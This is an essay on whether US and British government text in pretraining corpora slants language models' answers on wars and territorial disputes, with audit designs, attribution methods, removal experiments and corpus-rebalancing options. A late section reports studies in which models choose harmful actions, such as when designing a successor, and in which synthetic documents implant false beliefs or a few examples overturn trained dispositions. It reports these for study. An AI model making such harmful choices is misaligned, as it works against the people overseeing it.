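| Can the International Criminal Court try citizens of a non-member state for crimes in a member state? | Not without that state's consent: reflected in an executive order of February 2025 | Britain, France and Germany belong to the court, whose statute allows it; Israel objects | Russia and China also object |

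The American and European positions differ most clearly on the Golan. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 162 to 8, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution on Palestinian and Syrian rights to natural resources, including in the occupied Golan. The United States voted against it. Of the models Chupilkin tested, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini supported the resolution and DeepSeek abstained. This isn't a clean test of how the models view sovereignty over the Golan, because most of the resolution concerns the Palestinians.

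Washington's position on the Golan also changed in March 2019. The United States voted for Resolution 497 in 1981, so decades of American documents treat the territory as occupied. A model that calls it occupied could be repeating older American text, so an auditor would need to ask separately about the law before and after the change. Western Sahara poses a similar problem, because in October 2025 the Security Council took Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for negotiations, which brought the UN's language closer to Washington's. Auditors would also need to check each government's position again on the day they run the test.

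A single answer would prove little, because governments' positions overlap. On the International Criminal Court, for instance, a model that gave the American answer would also be giving the Russian and Chinese one. If a model gave the American answer to all four questions, the pattern would be much harder to explain by allied or Russian text. If it gave the American answer on armed groups but the European one on the Golan and the court, allied text or general Western opinion would explain the pattern better than American text alone.

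The table is less useful for distinguishing the influence of US allies from agreement with most of the world, because the Europeans and the General Assembly majority agree about the Golan. To separate the two, an auditor would need questions on which the allies join Washington in the minority. One candidate is the Assembly's 2024 resolution on an arms race in outer space, which passed by 128 votes to 50. A minority that large probably includes most US allies. All four of Chupilkin's models supported the resolution.

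The prompts should ask open questions, such as "What is the legal status of the Golan Heights?", with web search turned off. The auditor would then record which positions the model states as fact, which it attributes to a government and which it leaves out. The score depends on whose position the model repeats, so the auditor doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be. The answer "the United States recognises the Golan as Israeli, but most states do not" reports American policy without adopting it.

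The auditor could also swap the nationality of the accused in questions about the International Criminal Court. Neither Russia nor the United States is a member of the court, yet President Biden called its 2023 arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin justified. A model that applied the court's statute consistently would accept jurisdiction over both Russians and Americans for crimes in a member state. A model that accepted jurisdiction over Russians but not Americans would be reproducing a distinction found in American policy. Comparing versions of the model trained with and without US government text could show whether it learned the distinction from that text.

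## How to test whether government text causes the slant

To connect corpus shares with audit results, researchers need evidence that a particular body of text changed a particular kind of answer. They can trace a finished model's answer back to its training documents, or they can retrain the model without some of those documents and see whether the answer changes. Tracing takes far less compute, but retraining tests cause more directly.

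### Matching an answer to its training text

The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training text for passages that contain its exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose 4.6 trillion tokens of training text are public. It relies on infini-gram, a search engine that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the words that follow it. This groups all copies of a phrase together, so the software can find them without reading the rest. OLMoTrace finds the longest matches for each part of an answer, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compresses the index so that researchers can search larger collections.

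If a model used the State Department's phrase "ongoing international armed conflict", a search of its training data might find the department's statement and pages that quote or rebut it. The model could have learned the phrase from any of them, or produced it without them, because lawyers have long used the same words about other wars. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer.

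Exact matching can also miss a document that had an effect. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. Paraphrasing or translating a diplomatic statement breaks up matches in the same way.

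### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if the developer had trained the model without a given document. The basic formula, as given by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, is:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document and q is the answer. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each model parameter. If the gradients for z and q point in similar directions, training on the document made the answer more likely, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise that average loss.

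For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, an answer has gradient (2, 1), and two documents have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Without H, the documents score 2 and 0, so the first looks more influential. If H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, meaning the corpus constrains the first parameter four times as strongly as the second, the scores become 0.5 and 1.5, and the second document looks more influential.

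A real model has billions of parameters, so researchers must approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the loss, which is rarely true of language models. A more important problem for government text is that the formula estimates the effect of removing one document, but a foreign ministry repeats its position in hundreds. Removing one of them might not change the model's answer, even if removing all of them would. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant documents make attribution less accurate. *TiKMiX* (2025) extends the method to whole groups of documents, which is closer to what a test of government text needs.

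Researchers can now compute these estimates for a full pretraining corpus, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* for a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. The documents that most influenced a factual answer often did not state the fact, and a simple keyword search was better at finding documents that did. Many influential documents only made the model more likely to give a particular name or type of answer. In larger models trained on more text, the most influential documents were more likely to state the fact.

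Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores by retraining, mostly on English text from Common Corpus. They removed the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, confirmed which test items the new model got wrong, and checked whether influence functions would have picked out the removed sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% contained the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France.

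A framing such as "self-defence" is probably at least as hard to trace as a fact, because it can come from many documents that never mention the war in question. Influence scores could still help researchers choose which documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

### A removal experiment

The Common Pile is well suited to testing the effect of removing government text about foreign policy, because its text and mixing weights are public. The test would be affordable at the scale Kandpal and colleagues used to compare seven corpora, where each model had only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens.

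They also ran a small removal experiment, leaving out the datasets made for specific tasks, which were about 0.5% of the mixture. The average test score fell from 40.8 to 40.0, but they give no margin of error, so the drop could be chance. An experiment on government text could use the same method with more repetition.

1. **Select the text.** A classifier picks out passages on wars, sanctions, treaties and the use of force from the official American and British sources, and people check a sample.
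2. **Build three corpora of equal length.** The "kept" corpus is the original mixture. In the "removed" corpus, domestic text from the same sources fills the gap, so the model still sees as much official prose. In the "replaced" corpus, other states' official text takes its place, matched by length, date and topic. A British speech on Iraq from March 2003 might give way to an Iraqi or Russian letter to the Security Council from the same month.
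3. **Train the models.** For each random seed, the three models start with identical parameters and see all the unchanged documents in the same order.
4. **Apply identical post-training.** Every model gets the same examples in the same order, and the researchers save a copy of each base model.
5. **Compare the answers in pairs.** Two models answer the same question, and a judge who doesn't know which is which picks the answer more favourable to Washington. The judge sees each pair in both orders. The questions could come from the legal disputes on which the United States and its allies disagree.

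Including a corpus in which the government text is replaced matters because removing the text alone may be a weak test. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to pick examples expected to affect how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting their responses had much stronger effects. The experiment changed post-training data, so the result may not hold for pretraining.

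The researchers should keep the post-training identical because *It's the humans, not the data* found that this stage can greatly shift a model's preferences. Also testing the base models would show whether post-training had hidden an effect. Base models answer questions poorly, so the researchers could give them the start of a sentence about a strike and compare the probabilities of "self-defence" and "aggression" as the next word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using such probabilities where possible because they remove the randomness in which answer the model writes.

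### How much text and computing it would take

At the Common Pile's mixing weights, a training run of 28 billion tokens would include about 400 million from Hansard and 64 million from the US Government Publishing Office. If 5% of that text concerned foreign policy, the experiment would change about 23 million tokens, or 0.08% of the total, and the effect might be too small to detect. The researchers could run one version with the real share to test whether the Common Pile's own mixture has an effect, and another with ten times that share to test whether this kind of text can have one at all.

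A shortened run also changes how often the model sees each document. The full run passes through Hansard six times, but a random sample of 28 billion tokens would include most speeches no more than once. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that differences in repetition are why small experiments with data mixtures fail to predict larger ones. The shortened run could instead take 2.8% of every source and repeat it as often as the full run does. The experiment would then need only about 7 million tokens of distinct foreign-policy text, so finding matching documents from other states looks feasible.

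Each run would take roughly 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, assuming six calculations per parameter per token and 40% efficiency. Three corpora with six seeds each would require 18 runs, or about 3,600 chip-hours. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports about 80,000 chip-hours for more than 70 models, some trained for much longer. A university group could plausibly afford the 18 runs.

### How many questions to ask

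If the change to the corpus has no effect, the judge should prefer each model's answer about half the time. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists (80% power). For a choice between two answers, Miller's sample-size formula comes down to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780

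The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice that goes either way half the time, and 0.05 is the shift to detect. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many pairs.

| Preference to detect | Independent pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
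| 60% | about 200 |
| 80% | about 20 |

Twenty questions would be enough to detect an effect only if it were as large as the one Waight and colleagues found for scripted news. Official text scattered through pretraining would probably have a much smaller effect.

The pairs also have to be independent. If a researcher writes one scenario about a border strike and inserts ten pairs of countries, a model that reacts to the word "retaliated" in one version will probably react to it in all ten. If m prompts share a template and their results have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs as it would if they were independent.

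In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the correlation between results on variants of the same template. For school maths problems, this correlation, ρ, was about 0.74. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on 10 variants of each of 10 templates. If questions about conflicts were as closely correlated, 780 prompts from 78 templates would be equivalent to only about 100 independent ones. Extra variants would hardly help, since even an unlimited number from one template would be equivalent to only 1.35 independent questions. The 61 templates in *Poli-Bias* would then be equivalent to at most 82 independent questions, enough to detect a shift to about 65% but not to 55%.

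The correlation for framing could be much lower than for maths. Qiu found about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, and at that level 780 prompts in groups of ten would still give as much information as nearly 600 independent prompts. A pilot with a few dozen templates would give a rough estimate of the correlation before the researchers wrote the remaining templates.

### Why several seeds are needed

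More questions can't make up for having too few models. If all 780 pairs compare one model trained with the corpus and one trained without it, a clear result shows that those two models differ, but chance events in training could have caused the difference. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a removal test that used 50 seeds and 2,550 runs of a small model to average out this noise. That many runs would take too much compute at 1.7 billion parameters, but six seeds would allow a simple test. If the corpus had no effect, all six comparisons would go the same way only about 3% of the time. With five seeds the figure is 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

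The researchers should also compare kept models from different seeds with each other. Their corpora are the same, so any preference between them must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from one model. The choice of judge and the wording of the prompt also add errors, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that these don't shrink as the number of questions grows. Using two or three judges and several prompt wordings would therefore be better than asking one judge thousands more questions.

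### What the results would mean

The table compares the removed and replaced models with the kept models.

| Removed models | Replaced models | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less favourable to Washington | Less favourable | American and British official text causes some of the slant. A larger shift in the replaced models would mean that other states' text has its own effect. |
| Less favourable | No change | Official text on foreign policy has an effect whichever state wrote it, perhaps because it teaches the language governments use to justify force. |
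| No change | Less favourable | Other sources already supply the American framing, so the official text adds little, but other states' text can still shift the answers. |
| More favourable | Either | The removed text contained much criticism of US policy, for example from opposition members of Parliament or witnesses at hearings. |
| No change | No change | Official text has no detectable effect at this share and model size. |

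The first result would be the best evidence yet for the influence link, though only for a small model and this mixture. Because Hansard supplies so much of the official text, the researchers would also need to test a version with only the American text removed before attributing the effect to US government text. If the effect appeared in the base models but vanished after post-training, the corpus would matter less to users than to researchers.

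A finding of no effect could mean that the text has no influence or that the experiment was too weak to detect it. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as negligible, such as any preference between 45% and 55%, and test whether the true preference falls within that range. If it is exactly 50%, about 860 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of confirming that it is within the range.

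Researchers would also need a case in which the text should have an effect. They could invent two countries and a dispute between them, then add official statements from only one side to every corpus. No other text would mention the dispute, so any lean towards that side would have to come from the statements or from the countries' names. Swapping the names in half of the seeds would separate these two causes. If the models didn't learn even this lean, finding no effect from American text would be very weak evidence that it has none.

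### Remaining threats

Models of this size learn very little. The one trained on the Common Pile mixture got 29.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. It may not have learned enough about Article 51 to reflect a government's view of it. Repeating the experiment at the scale of Comma, with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, would need about 150 times as much computing for each run. Training models at several sizes smaller than Comma would need less computing and could show whether the effect grows with size.

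Official language would also remain in other parts of the corpus, such as encyclopedias, news and web pages. Sindlinger and colleagues' results suggest that this could hide much of the effect. When they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on facts well covered in Common Corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

The researchers could search the rest of the corpus for long runs of words from the removed documents and build a fourth version without those passages. If only the model trained on this version gave different answers, official wording would influence answers mainly through its copies, and removing the government sources alone would achieve little. But some of the copied passages would come from articles that criticise the official position, so removing them would also remove opposing views.

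Most of the Russian, Chinese and Iranian statements in the replaced corpus would be translations into English, and a model might treat them differently because of their style. To check for this, researchers could use only text from governments that publish in English, such as those of India, Nigeria and South Africa. They could also translate the American and British text into Russian and back, so that both sets carry similar traces of translation. The experiment would also provide little evidence about answers in other languages, since the Common Pile is almost entirely in English.

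The Common Pile contains very little journalism, so it has less text to offset the official accounts than an ordinary web corpus would. An effect found in a model trained on it could be smaller or absent in a commercial model. Running the same test on FineWeb would give better evidence about commercial models, but the researchers would first have to find the official text among trillions of tokens of web pages.

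## Changing the corpus

A developer who suspected that government text was slanting a model could give some governments' text less weight, add text from others, label every document with its source, or rewrite documents to name the author of each official claim. Most of the recent research relevant to these changes measures general ability, local knowledge or how AI systems behave, so applying it to descriptions of wars takes some guesswork.

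### Lowering a source's weight

Changing the mixing weights is the easiest correction because it requires no new text. Kandpal and colleagues set their weights largely by hand, after an automatic method called MixMin did no better. *Olmix* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, developed for Olmo 3. Developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixing weights, and use the predictions to choose a mixture.

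These methods aim at general ability, but a developer could add a score for framing, such as how much a model's answers change when an auditor swaps two countries' names. The developer would then use the regression to look for weights that shrink this gap without lowering the ordinary test scores much. However, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the sources that seem most useful in small training runs can differ from those that matter at full scale, so small models may be a poor guide. That result also concerns general ability, and framing could be even harder to predict because small models hold so little information about international law.

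Cutting all American official text would mostly remove patents and court decisions. A more precise correction would be to cap each state's share of the official documents about a given conflict. If a corpus has official text about a war from four states and the developer caps each state at 25% of it, all four must supply the same amount.

| State | Collected (million tokens) | Capped, one pass | Capped, up to six passes |
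| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Britain | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Iraq | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Russia | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 120 |

Without repetition, the cap removes 80% of the official text about the war. If the developer includes the Iraqi and Russian documents six times in the training data, the cap removes only half of the American text and none of the British. Either way, someone has to build software that identifies which conflict a document is about and which government wrote it, and the cap misses official statements that newspapers and other sites have copied.

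The effects of a cap may also be abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that a model may learn almost nothing from a fact-heavy source until that source's share of the mixture passes a threshold, according to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026). If models learn governments' legal arguments the way they learn facts, doubling the weight of Iraq's letters might have no effect, while a sixfold increase might have a large one.

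### How much other text the Common Pile would need

Excluding patents, American and British official text supplies 43.7 billion of the Common Pile's training tokens. A developer would need about 7.3 billion distinct tokens of other states' text (43.7 ÷ 6) to match this amount by training on each token six times, the most repetition that Kandpal and colleagues aimed for. At about four bytes per token, that is 29 gigabytes of filtered text, three times the size of Hansard.

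Much of the text to be matched has nothing to do with geopolitics, so a developer could try to match only the part about foreign policy. If that part makes up 5% of Hansard and of the Government Publishing Office's documents, and almost none of the court decisions and regulations, it supplies about 0.8 billion training tokens.

| Passes | Distinct tokens to match all 43.7 billion | Size | Distinct tokens to match foreign policy only | Size |
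| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43.7 billion | 175 GB | 0.84 billion | 3.3 GB |
| 4 | 10.9 billion | 44 GB | 0.21 billion | 0.8 GB |
| 6 | 7.3 billion | 29 GB | 0.14 billion | 0.6 GB |

The larger target is probably within reach in English, but it would be easy to meet with irrelevant text. India's higher courts write mostly in English and have put millions of judgments online. At 1,500 tokens each, five million judgments would supply 7.5 billion tokens, which would make the corpus look balanced but add almost nothing about war. Parliamentary debates from India, Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore would be more relevant, though their total size is hard to estimate.

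The smaller target looks easier to meet. The UN Digital Library supplies 1.8 billion tokens to Common Corpus, in six languages. If a third of those are in English, that is 0.6 billion tokens, four times what the developer needs with six passes over the text. The developer would have to exclude letters from the United States and Britain, and many of the remaining documents are budget papers or committee reports. Still, small states appear regularly in the UN's records, which is an unusual advantage. Each member state may give one speech in the General Assembly's annual general debate, and the UN publishes English versions. States have given more than ten thousand of these speeches since 1946. At 4,000 tokens each, they would supply about 40 million tokens, split much more evenly between countries than any web crawl.

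The Kremlin's website had 158,000 pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. If half are in English and average 1,000 tokens, they contain about 79 million tokens. Over six passes, that would supply more than half of the smaller target. A developer who took whatever was available could replace an American and British majority with a Russian one among the added documents, so the cap would have to apply to the new text too.

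Regional bodies publish less, but a single document can express the views of many states. In 2024, the African Union adopted a common position on how international law applies to cyberspace, on behalf of 55 states. If documents are weighted by token count, this one counts for less than one long congressional hearing, though an international lawyer would probably give it much more weight.

### Scanning and repeating

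Many older government records exist only on paper or as images, and scanned text shrinks during filtering. The Common Pile's scanned books from the Library of Congress lost about a quarter of their volume, and those from the Biodiversity Heritage Library lost almost two thirds. At those rates, 29 gigabytes of usable text would require 39 to 80 gigabytes of raw scanned text. Licensing text that is already online would be much cheaper than scanning. If the UN put an open licence on its whole website, for example, developers could add the site without scanning anything.

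Six passes may be too many. *Repetition Mismatch* cites earlier work in which up to about four passes through a dataset were as useful as new text, and further passes helped less. Li and colleagues tested one to seven passes on four kinds of text mixed with web pages. The best number for predicting unseen text of the same kind was about five for maths and lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the useful number of passes grows with the amount of training per parameter.

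It is unclear how often diplomatic letters could be repeated in training. Li and colleagues found that text can be repeated more often when it is easy to predict, which suggests that formulaic letters could be repeated many times. But *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* recommends repeating more predictable sources less. A developer could settle this by training a small test model. Li and colleagues recommend giving the test model the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as the full one. For Comma this ratio is about 143, so a 1.7-billion-parameter test model would need some 240 billion tokens, almost nine times as many as Kandpal and colleagues used in their small experiments.

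All of this research measures general ability or how well a model predicts text. Kandpal and colleagues note that repetition also increases memorisation. A model that reads a few Iranian letters six times might therefore learn to recite them without being able to apply Iran's argument to a new case.

### What translation would add and distort

English corpora mostly lack the text that the governments of Russia, China and Iran write for their own citizens, such as Duma debates and Iranian parliamentary speeches. Machine translation would add it. At two dollars per million tokens, translating 0.14 billion tokens would cost less than 300 dollars, and translating even 7.3 billion would cost about 15,000. Having lawyers check a sample would probably cost more than translating the smaller set.

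Anyone adding machine-translated text to the corpus would need to check the translations, because small wording choices can change a legal position. Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 war, calls in English for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which can mean "from the occupied territories", that is, all of them. Israel relies on the English wording, and Arab states have long cited the French. Software translating a French or Arabic statement about the resolution could easily add or drop the "the". It also has to choose between words like "militant" and "terrorist", and if it makes that choice the same way every time, it adds its own slant to every government's text.

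Few collections offer ready-made translations. Langlais and colleagues avoided machine translation altogether in Common Corpus. The Common Pile's rules are stricter in one respect. Kandpal and colleagues left out text written by language models trained on unlicensed data, because they were unsure whether anyone can put an open licence on such text. By that standard, a developer would need to translate or rewrite documents with a model trained only on open text.

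### Labelling each document's source

In ordinary pretraining, nothing identifies the source of a State Department briefing or an Iranian letter unless the text mentions it. A developer could add the source to the top of each document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this with web addresses for the first 90% of training. They didn't train the model to predict the addresses, and left them out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on general tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

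Labels could keep two governments' framings apart. Suppose 70% of the passages about the Natanz strike are American and 30% are Iranian. After "The strike was an act of", the American passages continue with "self-defence" 90% of the time and the Iranian ones 5% of the time. A model trained without labels learns the average:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 65%

With labels, the model can learn 90% for one source and 5% for the other. But users don't label their questions, and without a label the model's best prediction is still 65%. Labels therefore make it easier for the model to attribute a position, but they don't change its default answer. The developer would also need post-training examples in which the model names the government that holds each view.

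Some evidence from other subjects suggests that models can use labels in this way. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's web address before a prompt made the model write less toxic text. They also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model could therefore learn that two documents come from the same foreign ministry without learning that the ministry is a party to the dispute.

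*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labelling text with its web address made training more efficient, but labelling it by topic or quality did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other kinds of detailed labels can help too, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference to training speed. "US government" may therefore be too coarse a label, and the agency's web address might work better. However, web addresses would mislabel copied text. For example, a State Department statement reprinted by an encyclopedia would count as the encyclopedia's own.

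The test closest to geopolitics is *MAPLE* (2026), by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, who trained models on news labelled with its web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They counted how often changing only the country in the prompt moved a model's preference towards the right answer for both countries in a pair. The prompt named the country for every model in this comparison, but only some of the models had been trained with labels.

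| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The gains from labels were small, and size mattered far more. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of the training text, labels didn't make up for the missing text, so labelling can't replace adding other states' documents.

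Success on this test could even be harmful in a territorial dispute. A model should name different census agencies for India and Pakistan, but it shouldn't tell Indians that Kashmir is Indian and Pakistanis that it is Pakistani. A developer would have to train the model to use the label when reporting who holds a view but not when judging whether the view is correct.

Labels can also make models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in tests on artificial languages. Longer prompts removed the problem, but many questions to chatbots are short.

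A more ambitious approach is to train a model to cite the documents it learned from. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) proposes a test in which the model must give the titles of its training documents alongside its answers. If this approach worked for diplomatic text, a chatbot could name the letter behind "necessary and proportionate" without searching the web.

### Rewriting official claims

A developer could have a language model edit the text to attribute its claims, instead of adding a label. "The strikes were necessary and proportionate" would become "The United States told the Security Council that the strikes were necessary and proportionate." The attribution then stays with the claim when a later process splits the document or removes labels.

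The results of *From Reweighting to Rewriting* are a reason to try this, although they come from post-training on another subject. Rewriting every distinct document from Hansard and the Government Publishing Office would mean processing about 11 billion tokens. Rewriting only the assumed 5% on foreign policy would mean processing less than 0.6 billion.

Deciding what counts as a claim is harder than paying for the computing. "Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022" appears in many official statements, and rewriting it as "Western governments say that Russia invaded Ukraine" would cast doubt on a fact. If the software attributed only disputed claims, its developers would have to decide which claims are disputed. Hansard needs less rewriting because it already names each speaker. Most open licences allow editing, but the European Commission may require reusers not to distort a document's meaning,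 so a careful developer would keep the original with the new version.

Attribution may not make a model more cautious about a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and events. The models favored facts with a named source, and overall they favored governments most, followed by newspapers and then individuals. Adding "according to the State Department" could therefore make a claim more persuasive. Repeating the claim from a less favored source could reverse the preference for the more favored one.

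Those tests put the sources in the prompt, and training may work differently. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that asserted false facts. The documents' apparent credibility had little effect on how strongly the models adopted the claims. Stating the claims directly and consistently across documents had more effect. If official text works the same way, a model may absorb a government's position from many consistent statements even when each one is attributed to the government. An experiment on rewriting should therefore check whether the model starts to attribute the claim or just repeats it with more confidence.

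### Whether added text survives post-training

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a fairly small amount of added text still affects a model after post-training. Both are about the behaviour of AI systems and do not directly cover wars.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic stories about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text. They then asked the models to choose between a safe and a harmful action in situations such as designing a successor.

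| Change to the corpus | Harmful choices by base model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of harmful AI added | 51% |
| Stories of safe AI added | 9% |

Adding the safe stories worked better than removing text, even though the removal filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the safe stories chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. After post-training, the model trained on stories of harmful AI also made fewer harmful choices than the model with no added text, so post-training may reverse the effect of added text.

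Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each test question, all pointing to the same answer. A developer working with diplomatic letters would lack this advantage, because real letters are less uniform and each covers only a few disputes. Tice and colleagues did see the benefit extend to questions for which they had written no documents, where harmful choices fell from 40% to 6%.

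They also found that adding the text only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. That suggests an experiment that would take little compute, which is to add other states' foreign-policy text to the last 38 billion training tokens of the Common Pile. That stage includes none of the Common Pile's dedicated official sources. Repeating 0.14 billion tokens of the added text three times would make it about 1.1% of the stage.

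Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, are more pessimistic. They trained base models on documents about an invented shipping business in which AI dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a large model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13%.

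These results are compatible, because the post-training in the first study didn't deliberately contradict the added text and the changed examples in the second did. A developer who rebalances a corpus to change how a model frames geopolitics should therefore also search the post-training data for one-sided answers about conflicts, since a few hundred might undo the change.

A model's knowledge seems to last longer than its preferences. After the 164 examples, the model could still describe the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. So after post-training, a model might still be able to describe Iran's legal argument but no longer give it any weight. That would be acceptable in a chatbot that only needs to report both sides, but not in one that drafts reports or makes decisions, and asking the model for its opinion wouldn't reveal the problem.

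### Objections to rebalancing

Text from governments that control their media may bring its own slant, as scripted Chinese news did in Waight and colleagues' experiment. A developer can leave out state news and accept only documents in which a government states its position, but these can also mislead. On 24 February 2022, Russia sent the Security Council a letter that presented its invasion of Ukraine as self-defence under Article 51. A model needs that letter to report Russia's claim accurately, but it may repeat the claim as fact. American documents carry the same risk, including those from 2003 about Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

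Equal amounts of text may also have unequal effects. In Hansard, opposition members attack the government's case for war, whereas a foreign ministry tends to repeat the same position. If consistency matters as much as *Believe It or Not* suggests, a million tokens from the ministry could influence a model more than a million from Parliament. Matching token counts would then overcorrect. A developer should start with less ministry text than parliamentary text and add more only if audits still show a slant.

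Removing American text also has drawbacks. Congressional documents include some of the best evidence against American policy, such as the Senate's 2014 report on the CIA's torture of detainees. A model trained without them might know less about international law and be less able to criticise the United States. This is a strong objection to removing whole sources, but a weaker one to capping their share of the text about a particular war, and it hardly applies to adding text. Tice and colleagues' results also favour adding text over removing it, although they studied a different subject.

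Someone also has to choose the target balance of views. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political positions closely match their training data, but they don't recommend equal amounts of every view. They consider real neutrality impossible, partly because giving every opinion the same chance could violate constitutions or human rights. The choice is even more contentious when the views are those of different states, because each baseline leads to a different balance.

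Leaving the corpus unchanged is also a choice. The Common Pile's weights heavily favour Hansard over the Government Publishing Office, though Kandpal and colleagues did not choose them with accounts of the Iraq war in mind. A developer could publish the weights and the reasons for them so that others could train on a different balance. A more modest goal than equality would be to include the main legal arguments of every party to a conflict often enough for the model to learn them. Auditors could test this by asking the model to state each side's case, and nobody would have to decide how much space each side deserves.

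### Corrections after pretraining

Correcting a finished model usually takes much less computing than training a new one on a changed corpus. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, while Baines and colleagues reversed a model's behaviour with 164 examples. A developer could write a few hundred answers that set out each government's legal position and say who disputes it, then add them to the post-training data. Later training that included contrary examples could reverse this correction in the same way. Adding an instruction to the prompt is easier still, but asking for an unbiased answer had little consistent effect in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*.

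Post-training examples are a poor way to supply missing documents. If a model has never read Algeria's position on Western Sahara, training it to sound balanced may only teach it to invent one, much as ChatGPT invented support for the views it attributed to ten countries. Web search can find the missing document as well as statements issued after the model's training ended, so for current wars it is probably a better remedy than any change to the corpus.

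But search brings back the problem of copied text. If three of five search results repeat the same American statement, the repetition could sway the model regardless of which source it would otherwise trust. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preference between types of source. Those preferences generally rank governments first, so a developer using the method for questions about war might also want to weaken the models' trust in official claims.
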